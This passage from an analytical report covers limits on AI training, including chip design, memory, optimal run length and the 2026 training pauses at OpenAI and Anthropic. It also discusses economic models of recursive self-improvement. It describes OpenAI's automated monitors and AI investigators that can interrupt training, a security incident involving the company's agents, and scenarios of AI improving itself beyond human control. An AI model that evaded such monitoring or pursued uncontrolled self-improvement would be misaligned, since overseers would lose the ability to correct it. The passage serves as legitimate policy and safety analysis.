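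Memory supply is another limit. In June 2026, a Reuters report in TechCentral described AI laboratories as struggling to get enough computing power. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Reuters that surging demand for memory was holding down the company's profit margin on custom AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung supply the memory for those chips. Tan was talking about cost, so his comment doesn't show that a memory shortage has delayed a training run. Better design tools don't increase the supply of memory, and if AI lets more companies design their own chips, more of them will compete for what SK Hynix and Samsung can make.

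Memory also affects how large a model is worth training. Nvidia's NVL72 systems have 14 or 20 terabytes of closely connected memory, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes in its older eight-chip servers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued that a very large model is expensive to serve on the older machines, and that OpenAI would probably have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough NVL72s, in mid to late 2026. A company in that position could train a larger model sooner, but would have to charge a high price for it or ration its use.

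Someone also has to build and power the data centres. GPT-5 used less computation in pre-training than the model before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to the time even the richest AI companies need to build data centres large enough to keep up the earlier growth. Some people instead took it as a sign that larger runs were no longer worthwhile. If the article is right, faster research wouldn't have made the largest runs possible any sooner.

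Investors decide how much computing capacity a developer can afford. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Money alone can't start a training run the next month, because suppliers still have to deliver what the company orders. But a company that orders early gets its chips first, so today's investment may determine who can train a very large model in a year or two.

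### Why faster design won't mean constant tape-outs

Even if AI halves the time needed to design a chip, new chips won't necessarily appear twice as often. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that he doubts his team will do projects as fast as Jalapeño back to back, because the underlying technologies would not be mature enough for another tape-out so soon. He also doesn't want to tape out a chip that is only 2% better than the last one, because "it's not worth it to change a fleet".

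Suppose a new manufacturing process becomes available every 24 months and a company wants each of its chips to use the latest one. If the design stage takes 18 months, the engineers start six months after the previous process arrived. If AI cuts the design stage to nine months, they can start nine months later, but the chip comes out on the same date. Starting later would let them learn more about the models the chip has to run, which could be valuable because a chip can take years to reach a data centre.

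Ho's point about the fleet is less convincing for a company that is growing quickly. OpenAI could put a slightly better chip into new data centres and leave the old ones alone. But each new design needs its own expensive masks and months of testing and software work, which a 2% gain would rarely justify, though a 20% gain might.

Ho's schedule is quite fast despite these limits. By September 2026, less than a year after Jalapeño's tape-out, OpenAI's second chip was close to tape-out. The two projects overlapped, so the wait between tape-outs can be much shorter than the about 30 months Jalapeño took from first hires to deployment. But Nvidia's schedule still matters more than Ho's for OpenAI's next frontier model.

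### How long should a run last?

A developer that already has its chips may still do better to wait, because a later run can use better methods and chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule mentioned earlier, that with a fixed finishing date the best length for a run is 1/g.

Here g is the yearly rate at which methods and chips together improve. For a run of length L that has to finish by date T, the effective computation is proportional to:

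E = L × e<sup>g(T−L)</sup>

A longer run raises the first factor and lowers the second. Taking the derivative with respect to L gives:

dE/dL = (1 − gL) × e<sup>g(T−L)</sup>

For any fixed finishing date, starting earlier helps if the run's length L is less than 1/g and hurts if it is more. At exactly 1/g, the slightly worse methods and chips would cancel out the gain from an extra day of training.

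The estimate of 8.6 months from Epoch AI's growth rates is quite uncertain, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This is mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve.

Suppose AI now doubles the rate of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, so that methods improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Then g is 2 × ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 2.5, and the best length for a training run falls to 4.8 months. A developer that must finish on 31 December 2027 should start in early August instead of mid-April. It then has a better model to release on the same date. Faster research is therefore a reason to start later and train for a shorter time.

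The effect may be small in practice, because many frontier runs have lasted only about three months, and companies that already train for that long would have little reason to change. At today's rates, a three-month run achieves 67% of the effective computation of the best run that finishes on the same date. If algorithms improved twice as fast, it would achieve 91%. Algorithms would have to improve about 40-fold a year for three months to be the best length.

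The best length for a training run also depends on what else improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues calculated it for several cases, using older estimates in which algorithmic progress was slower.

| What the developer gains by waiting | Combined growth rate per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Better hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
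| Better hardware and a larger budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| All three | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | Not a single rate | 10.2 months |

The last case is longer because a developer that can add chips later can start with the money it has and buy more as funds arrive, instead of waiting for a larger budget. But it keeps the methods it chose at the start, so algorithmic progress still favours a shorter run. Doubling the rate of that progress in the same equations reduces the 10.2 months to about 6.8.

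Other considerations favour even shorter runs. A company that rents chips can wait until close to its deadline and then use many more of them at once, although this is hard when a run needs a large share of the available chips. Committing to one set of methods for most of a year is also risky because future progress is uncertain. Long runs are also harder to keep going, because chips fail and engineers find mistakes that force them to discard part of the work.

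The weakest assumption is probably the fixed deadline. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compares the model with past runs. Their lengths are consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but don't support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. A reply in the same post still defends a limit of about a year, and adds that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. If so, runs are short more because of competition than because developers follow the model's formula.

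The limit will matter more if runs continue to get longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs reach their maximum useful length, developers can sustain that growth only by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres. They would then depend even more on the companies that supply the chips and buildings.

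### OpenAI's pauses

Developers sometimes decide to wait even when they have everything they need to start a training run, as OpenAI and Anthropic did four times in the second half of 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July to early August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Length not published |
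| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The first pause followed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. It was also concerned about early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

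The September pause followed another incident. During it, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. Training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. AI may have shortened the pause, since people would have needed longer to run the same tests, but OpenAI has published no comparison.

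OpenAI also reported how its GPU assignments changed after 7 August, when it began requiring Astra to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

These three figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the work OpenAI analysed. If the total was 100 GPUs before the restrictions, Astra-class models used about 25 and other models about 75. Afterwards, Astra-class models used about 10 and the others 87 or 88, so the total fell by only about 2%.

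In July, however, researchers couldn't switch to another model because OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service that all this training relied on, so the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. When training resumed under tighter restrictions, most of the Astra-class work until 6 August was meant to test the new safeguards.

The comparison suggests that a company can delay its most capable model without slowing the rest of its research nearly as much. Researchers who lose access to that model will use the chips for other work, and some of what they learn may later help with the restricted model. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and argues that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power a restriction frees. But the August figures cover one week of one kind of training, and they measure where the chips went, not how useful the other experiments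 were.

Safeguards can also slow a run down after it starts. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a company can't add chips to cover this, work that used to take ten days will take up to 12. The overhead varies a lot between kinds of training, so the 20% figure can't be applied to a whole run.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares.

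By the end of November, Anthropic had also announced a delay, putting off pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei, who announced the delay in an essay, wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

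Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, UA.News reports. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 other employees. If fewer people work on better training methods, the delay could set progress back by more than six weeks. But starting later may also help the run. At the rates of improvement Epoch AI uses, a run of the same length that starts six weeks later has about 17% more effective computation.

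Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is also large compared with the time AI might save. In the earlier example, AI's help with research saved about five of the 20 months a laboratory normally needs for a new model, and a six-week delay would cancel roughly a quarter of that saving.

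Outsiders can't check how long the delay is because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, they never saw the original date and won't see when pre-training begins. Anthropic had listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk in its share prospectus on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, because a delay in pre-training affects later models, not those it has already trained.

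Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major stock index, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors weren't worried about the delay. If investors come to see delays as costly, Anthropic's leaders will have a stronger reason to avoid them than before the company was listed.

Anthropic has also adopted a smaller restriction. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. The rule depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which work counts as safety research, and the same study can easily serve both safety and capabilities.

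### Can an AI system stop a run?

AI systems don't choose the date of a training run. OpenAI says its people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, but alerts from its automated monitors can now lead to an interruption. Small detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

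How models behave in tests also affects the schedule. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and Anthropic delayed its run partly to improve alignment. If a new model behaves badly, its developer may have to delay the next run even when the chips are ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects monitorability (how well people can tell what a model is doing) and alignment to be the limits on progress in the near future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). AI that speeds up alignment research could therefore bring a run forward even if it did not improve training methods.

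### Who should set the pace?

People inside the AI companies have been calling for a slower pace since the summer. In June, Anthropic published a post on models that improve themselves. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes the post as a call for a global pause, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) reports that laboratory staff signed a letter asking the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier" in case this became necessary, and that the July incident made many people more alarmed. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

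The usual objection to a voluntary pause is that competitors will carry on. A 2026 report, as summarised by Fudan University, proposes a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped. A company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they can't tell whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

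One proposal is to set a series of capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although competitors might learn something from this.

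Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so a company could keep to a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable at that stage. The two companies now publish the same measurement, which could make an agreement easier. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three proposals, but the article expressed doubt that all frontier developers would agree on one.

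Amodei wants a federal law instead of leaving the decision to the companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Tech Trenches reports that it would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable".

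Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is an argument against a pause in the United States alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. thezvi also thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei does, which would allow a longer delay. thezvi supports most of the proposed law but doubts that risk reports and tests will change much unless someone has the power to act on the results.

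The Trump administration and members of Congress renewed an effort in June 2026 to block state AI laws, Axios reported. States have so far done most of the regulating, so blocking their laws without passing a strong federal one would leave the pace largely to the companies. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the administration has also planned to vet frontier models before companies release them widely. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body that would test models. Pre-release checks control when customers get a model, but they don't control when a company starts training it. A company could train a model and use it for its own research while waiting for approval to release it. Amodei's proposal would close part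 of this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

In early December 2026, OpenAI was training its most capable models again, and Anthropic had put off pre-training its next one until at least January. No shared limit bound either company, and Congress hadn't passed the law Amodei wants. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

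## Could faster design cycles speed themselves up?

METR's finding about Anthropic is consistent with two possibilities. AI may have sped up the company's work once, with the pace staying constant after that. Or each better model may speed up work on the next one, so that the pace keeps rising.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if AI does all the research, progress can slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. So a machine better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, wouldn't necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it would.

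### The growth equation

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI research, it is:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same performance. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, based on the training needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

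Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δL<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. As A rises, a company that relies on people has to keep hiring to hold this rate steady. The rate stays constant when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as labour, and this ratio is the returns to research, r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It uses cumulative effort because doubling the staff overnight doesn't double the technology overnight.

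Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year, λ is 1 and nothing else limits the research.

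| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 372 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 87 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of them would take only 41 months. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, even though AI still does all the research. A lower λ makes these times change more slowly, but the dividing line between shrinking and growing doubling times stays at r = 1.

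Davidson and colleagues cite human population growth as a historical example of acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people produced more ideas for growing food. Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to end eventually, since r falls as a technology approaches its physical limits.

### How large is r?

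Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with the research behind them. Davidson and colleagues report those estimates as about 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common way of solving planning problems) and 3.5 for problem solvers. Each estimate is very uncertain, and they fall on both sides of 1.

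None of the four is a frontier language model, and all of them measure only how efficiently software can do a task it could already do. Better AI research also produces models that can do new things, which should raise r, while a shortage of chips for experiments should lower it. Davidson and Houlden adjusted r in both directions and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson, who also allowed for limited computing power, considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range.

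In the table, five doublings take less than three years at one end of Eth and Davidson's range and 31 years at the other. The agreement between the two ranges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson helped produce both. The historical data come from human researchers, and AI researchers may be better or worse at building on earlier work.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues estimated r for the software loop, for a loop that improves chips, and for one that makes more of them. They also gave rough odds that each loop could keep accelerating by itself if no regulation or other human obstacle held it back.

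| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance of acceleration | Time for one trip round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | Weeks or months |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | A year or more |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | Years |

Their chip-technology loop extends beyond the design of a single chip to all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. They started with an r of about 5 for this research as a whole and cut it to 3, assuming that human thought accounts for 60% of its inputs. They then doubled it to 6, because cheaper computing also allows developers to train more capable models, and reduced it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement, and experts who believe current chip technology is near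 its limits would put it lower.

In the production loop, AI needs robots that can build chip factories. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots would raise r further. Scarce materials could lower it, though innovation has usually more than made up for scarcity.

The loops can also work together. Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values, so a software loop at 0.7 and a chip-technology loop at 0.6 would each fade alone but accelerate together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These odds are not much higher than those for the strongest loop alone because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, if smarter AI helps little with research, all three loops become weaker.

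A loop with a high r can still be slow if each cycle takes a long time. Suppose AI improves software by 10% every three months and doubles the performance of chips every two years. Software then improves by 46% a year and chips by 41%, so the two loops look about equally strong. But AI researchers can use the first software gain after three months, while they have to wait two years for the new chip. Over the next year or two, a modest software loop can therefore matter more than a chip loop with a much higher r.

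Better models also bring in more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data, creating a further loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation because they expect it to be slower. The loop also depends on people outside the industry. They cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

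### How much is a 14% better chip worth?

OpenAI's work for AMD gives a rough idea of how much AI can add in one chip-design cycle. Suppose hardware normally improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.35 for performance per dollar. A 14% gain would then equal ln 1.14/ln 1.4, or 0.39 years, about five months of normal progress.

This is unrelated to the five-month figure in OpenAI's announcement, which claimed a year of progress in less than five months. A 14% gain would be a year of progress only if designs normally improved by 14% a year. That is much slower than 1.4 times a year, but both rates could be right because PPA and price-performance measure different things.

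PPA describes only a circuit design. Price-performance is how much computing a customer gets for a dollar, so it also depends on memory, packaging, the manufacturing process and the maker's profit margin. If AI shrinks a block by 14%, and that block takes up 40% of the chip, the chip becomes 5.6% smaller. If silicon makes up half the cost of the finished system, and its cost falls in line with area, the system becomes about 2.8% cheaper. When price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, that saving equals about one month of progress, while a 14% cut in the cost of the whole system would equal about five.

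Saving power could help more. If a whole chip used 14% less electricity, a data centre with a fixed supply could run up to 16% more chips. But power may account for only part of OpenAI's best-case 14%, so even five months may be an overestimate.

Suppose AI adds the full 14% to every chip generation and each generation takes two years. Hardware would then improve by a factor of 2.23 per generation instead of 1.96, which raises the yearly factor from 1.4 to about 1.5. Progress would be faster, but it would accelerate only if the better chips led to AI that added more than 14% to the next generation, and still more to the one after. OpenAI expects further gains on AMD's designs, but there is a limit to how small and efficient each circuit can become, and AMD's engineers had already optimised theirs heavily.

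Software researchers can produce a similar gain much sooner. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 14% improvement takes about six weeks.

### Do more AI researchers need more chips?

In the growth equation, progress depends only on labour and the difficulty of finding ideas. Real researchers also need compute to run experiments. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computing power allows, but each copy also needs compute for its experiments.

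A fixed stock of chips for experiments lowers r, even if labour is a fairly good substitute for experiments. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, r falls to 0.55 times what it would be if both inputs grew together. An r of 1.4 would become 0.77, and progress would gradually slow. Progress would accelerate on the same chips only if the original r were above about 1.8.

The problem is worse if labour and experiment compute are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Suppose r would be 3 if both inputs grew together, a value very favourable to acceleration. The table shows what happens when only AI labour grows and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

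| Growth in AI labour | Pace of research | Effective r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.14 |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 0.70 |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 0.33 |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 0.04 |

This pace doesn't account for any change in how hard ideas are to find. Progress accelerates at first, but effective r falls below 1 once labour has grown about 2.4 times. After that, almost all the extra AI researchers are waiting for chips.

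Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) by looking at how AI companies' use of labour and computing changed with the relative prices of the two. Their answer depended on how they modelled frontier experiments. If a company's experiment compute and the compute its largest model needs both grow tenfold, the company can run more experiments as long as researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas at close to full size, it can run no more experiments than before, and a shortage of chips is much more likely to hold it back. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

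There are several replies to the bottleneck argument. Eth and Davidson had already allowed for limited computing power, and their range still extends to 2. Greenblatt thinks the elasticity is closer to 1 than to 0.5. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the chips it already has. When efficiency doubles, researchers can train twice as many experimental models of the same capability.

That last reply leads back to Whitfill and Wu's problem. Experiments that use less compute help only if researchers can still learn from models of the same capability. If each new idea needs testing on the most capable model available, developers may use up the efficiency gain by making the test model larger. Researchers test ideas on both small and larger models, so current practice doesn't settle whether the most capable models are needed.

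Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling this with an experiment in which an AI company randomly gives teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

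### Why a minimum delay prevents infinite growth

In the growth equation, progress feeds back continuously, so if r is above 1, A grows towards infinity as it nears a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Few if any researchers think this would actually happen, but many use such curves to describe how explosive progress might be before it reaches a limit.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the result changes when feedback comes in separate steps. A new chip can't help design its successor until it is built, and a new model can't help until it is trained. Ord proves that growth then has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times (the time each trip round the loop takes) add up to a finite total and capability keeps growing without limit over the steps.

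If each generation takes half as long as the last (1, ½, ¼ and so on), the times add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. There can then be an asymptote even if each generation adds only the same small amount. If the times instead shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however much each generation adds.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they will need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The computers would reach infinite speed after four years.

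Fabrication alone would prevent this. Suppose the first design stage takes 20 months, and each chip generation doubles the speed of the AI researchers who design the next, so that each later design stage takes half as long as the one before. The table compares three cases: design alone, design plus four months for fabrication, and design plus 14 months, the time between Jalapeño's tape-out and its planned deployment.

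| Chip generation | Speed compared with the start | Month finished: design only | With a 4-month minimum delay | With a 14-month minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 20 | 24 | 34 |
| 3 | 8 times | 35 | 47 | 77 |
| 5 | 32 times | 39 | 59 | 109 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 40 | 80 | 180 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 40 | 120 | 320 |

Without the delay, every later generation arrives before month 40. With the delay, the design stage soon takes almost no time, and each generation takes as long as the stages that AI can't shorten. Speed doubles with each generation, so it grows by a factor of 8 a year if those stages take four months and 1.8 a year if they take 14. Growth is exponential in both cases, and there is no date at which speed becomes infinite. Overlapping projects would bring chips out more often, but they wouldn't shorten the loop, because each chip still has to exist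 before it can help design another.

The software loop has shorter delays. Ord's examples from all the loops range from seconds for improving the scaffold (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent), to months for designing better pre-training, to decades for replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology. He expects very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same, since a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

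Ord therefore thinks progress is more likely to speed up for a while, settle into a faster exponential as AI replaces human work and generation times fall to some minimum, and later level off. He also warns that we can't tell from a few months of rising growth rates whether an asymptote lies ahead. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look explosive, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

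Even with a minimum delay and no asymptote, progress could be too fast to manage if each step brings a much larger gain than the last. Suppose each trip round a software loop takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level would go to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in 15 months. No one has evidence that AI research would behave like this. Ord makes a similar point about a steady tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

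He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Generation times should be easier to measure than r, and they would show which stages still limit the overall speed.

### Is today's feedback strong enough?

Full automation isn't necessary for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's current contribution is already enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to be greater than 1:

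(returns to research) × (increase in research effort from better AI) × (increase in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, measured by the number of staff at frontier laboratories and the supply of AI chips. All three have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

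They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In past models, tripling training computation was associated with a rise of about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With returns of 1, a tripling of efficiency sustains itself only if it also triples research effort. Since a tripling adds about 7 points, each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

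The middle quantity is the hardest to measure, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, in line with METR's first trial. For the end of the period, they use the median answer of 4x from Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview. Going from 1x to 4x over 16 points is a compounded increase of 9% per point, well below 15%.

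They believe the figure of 4 is too high, so the real feedback may be even weaker. Research effort also includes computing power, so with Greenblatt's labour exponent, 4 times as much output per person multiplies research effort by only about 2.1, or 5% per point.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all stages of training, compared with threefold in pre-training alone. With the other figures unchanged, returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 5% estimate would still be too low. If algorithms improve only threefold a year and research effort is growing faster than that, returns are below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

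Effort is probably growing faster now. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. No AI company has published how much of its research budget it spends on running such agents, so outsiders can't tell how much this growth adds to total effort.

An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent increase would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to have grown. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when AI was hardly any use for research.

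In later answers, Anthropic's staff credited the newest internal model with twice the uplift of Mythos 5, which would fit a stronger feedback loop. This doubling would exceed the threshold of 15% per index point if the two models were fewer than five points apart, or fewer than three after allowing for the computing part of research. The evidence is too weak to conclude that Anthropic has passed the threshold, but it is a reason to measure the effect better.

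A loop could also cross the threshold and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast, so AI that is good at improving kernels soon has few improvements left to make. Training data could also become scarce. Some algorithms may be useful only at a larger scale, so a company that finds them early would still have to wait for enough chips to use them.

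AI might also become much better at improving training code without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers can easily check whether a program runs faster. Narrow acceleration could still speed itself up, since that requires only the skills that improve the next model. It would affect the rest of the economy much less than broad acceleration would, unless one of the improvements turned out to be a more general way of learning.

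In a note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill of METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To narrow the range, they want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

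## What do takeoff forecasts assume about AI assistance, and how have they fared?

Anyone who forecasts takeoff speed has to assume how much AI at each level of ability will help researchers. Early forecasters mostly guessed. In 2026, forecasters could use staff surveys, company data and METR's investigation of Anthropic, and some moved their dates by years.

### Davidson's model and AI 2027

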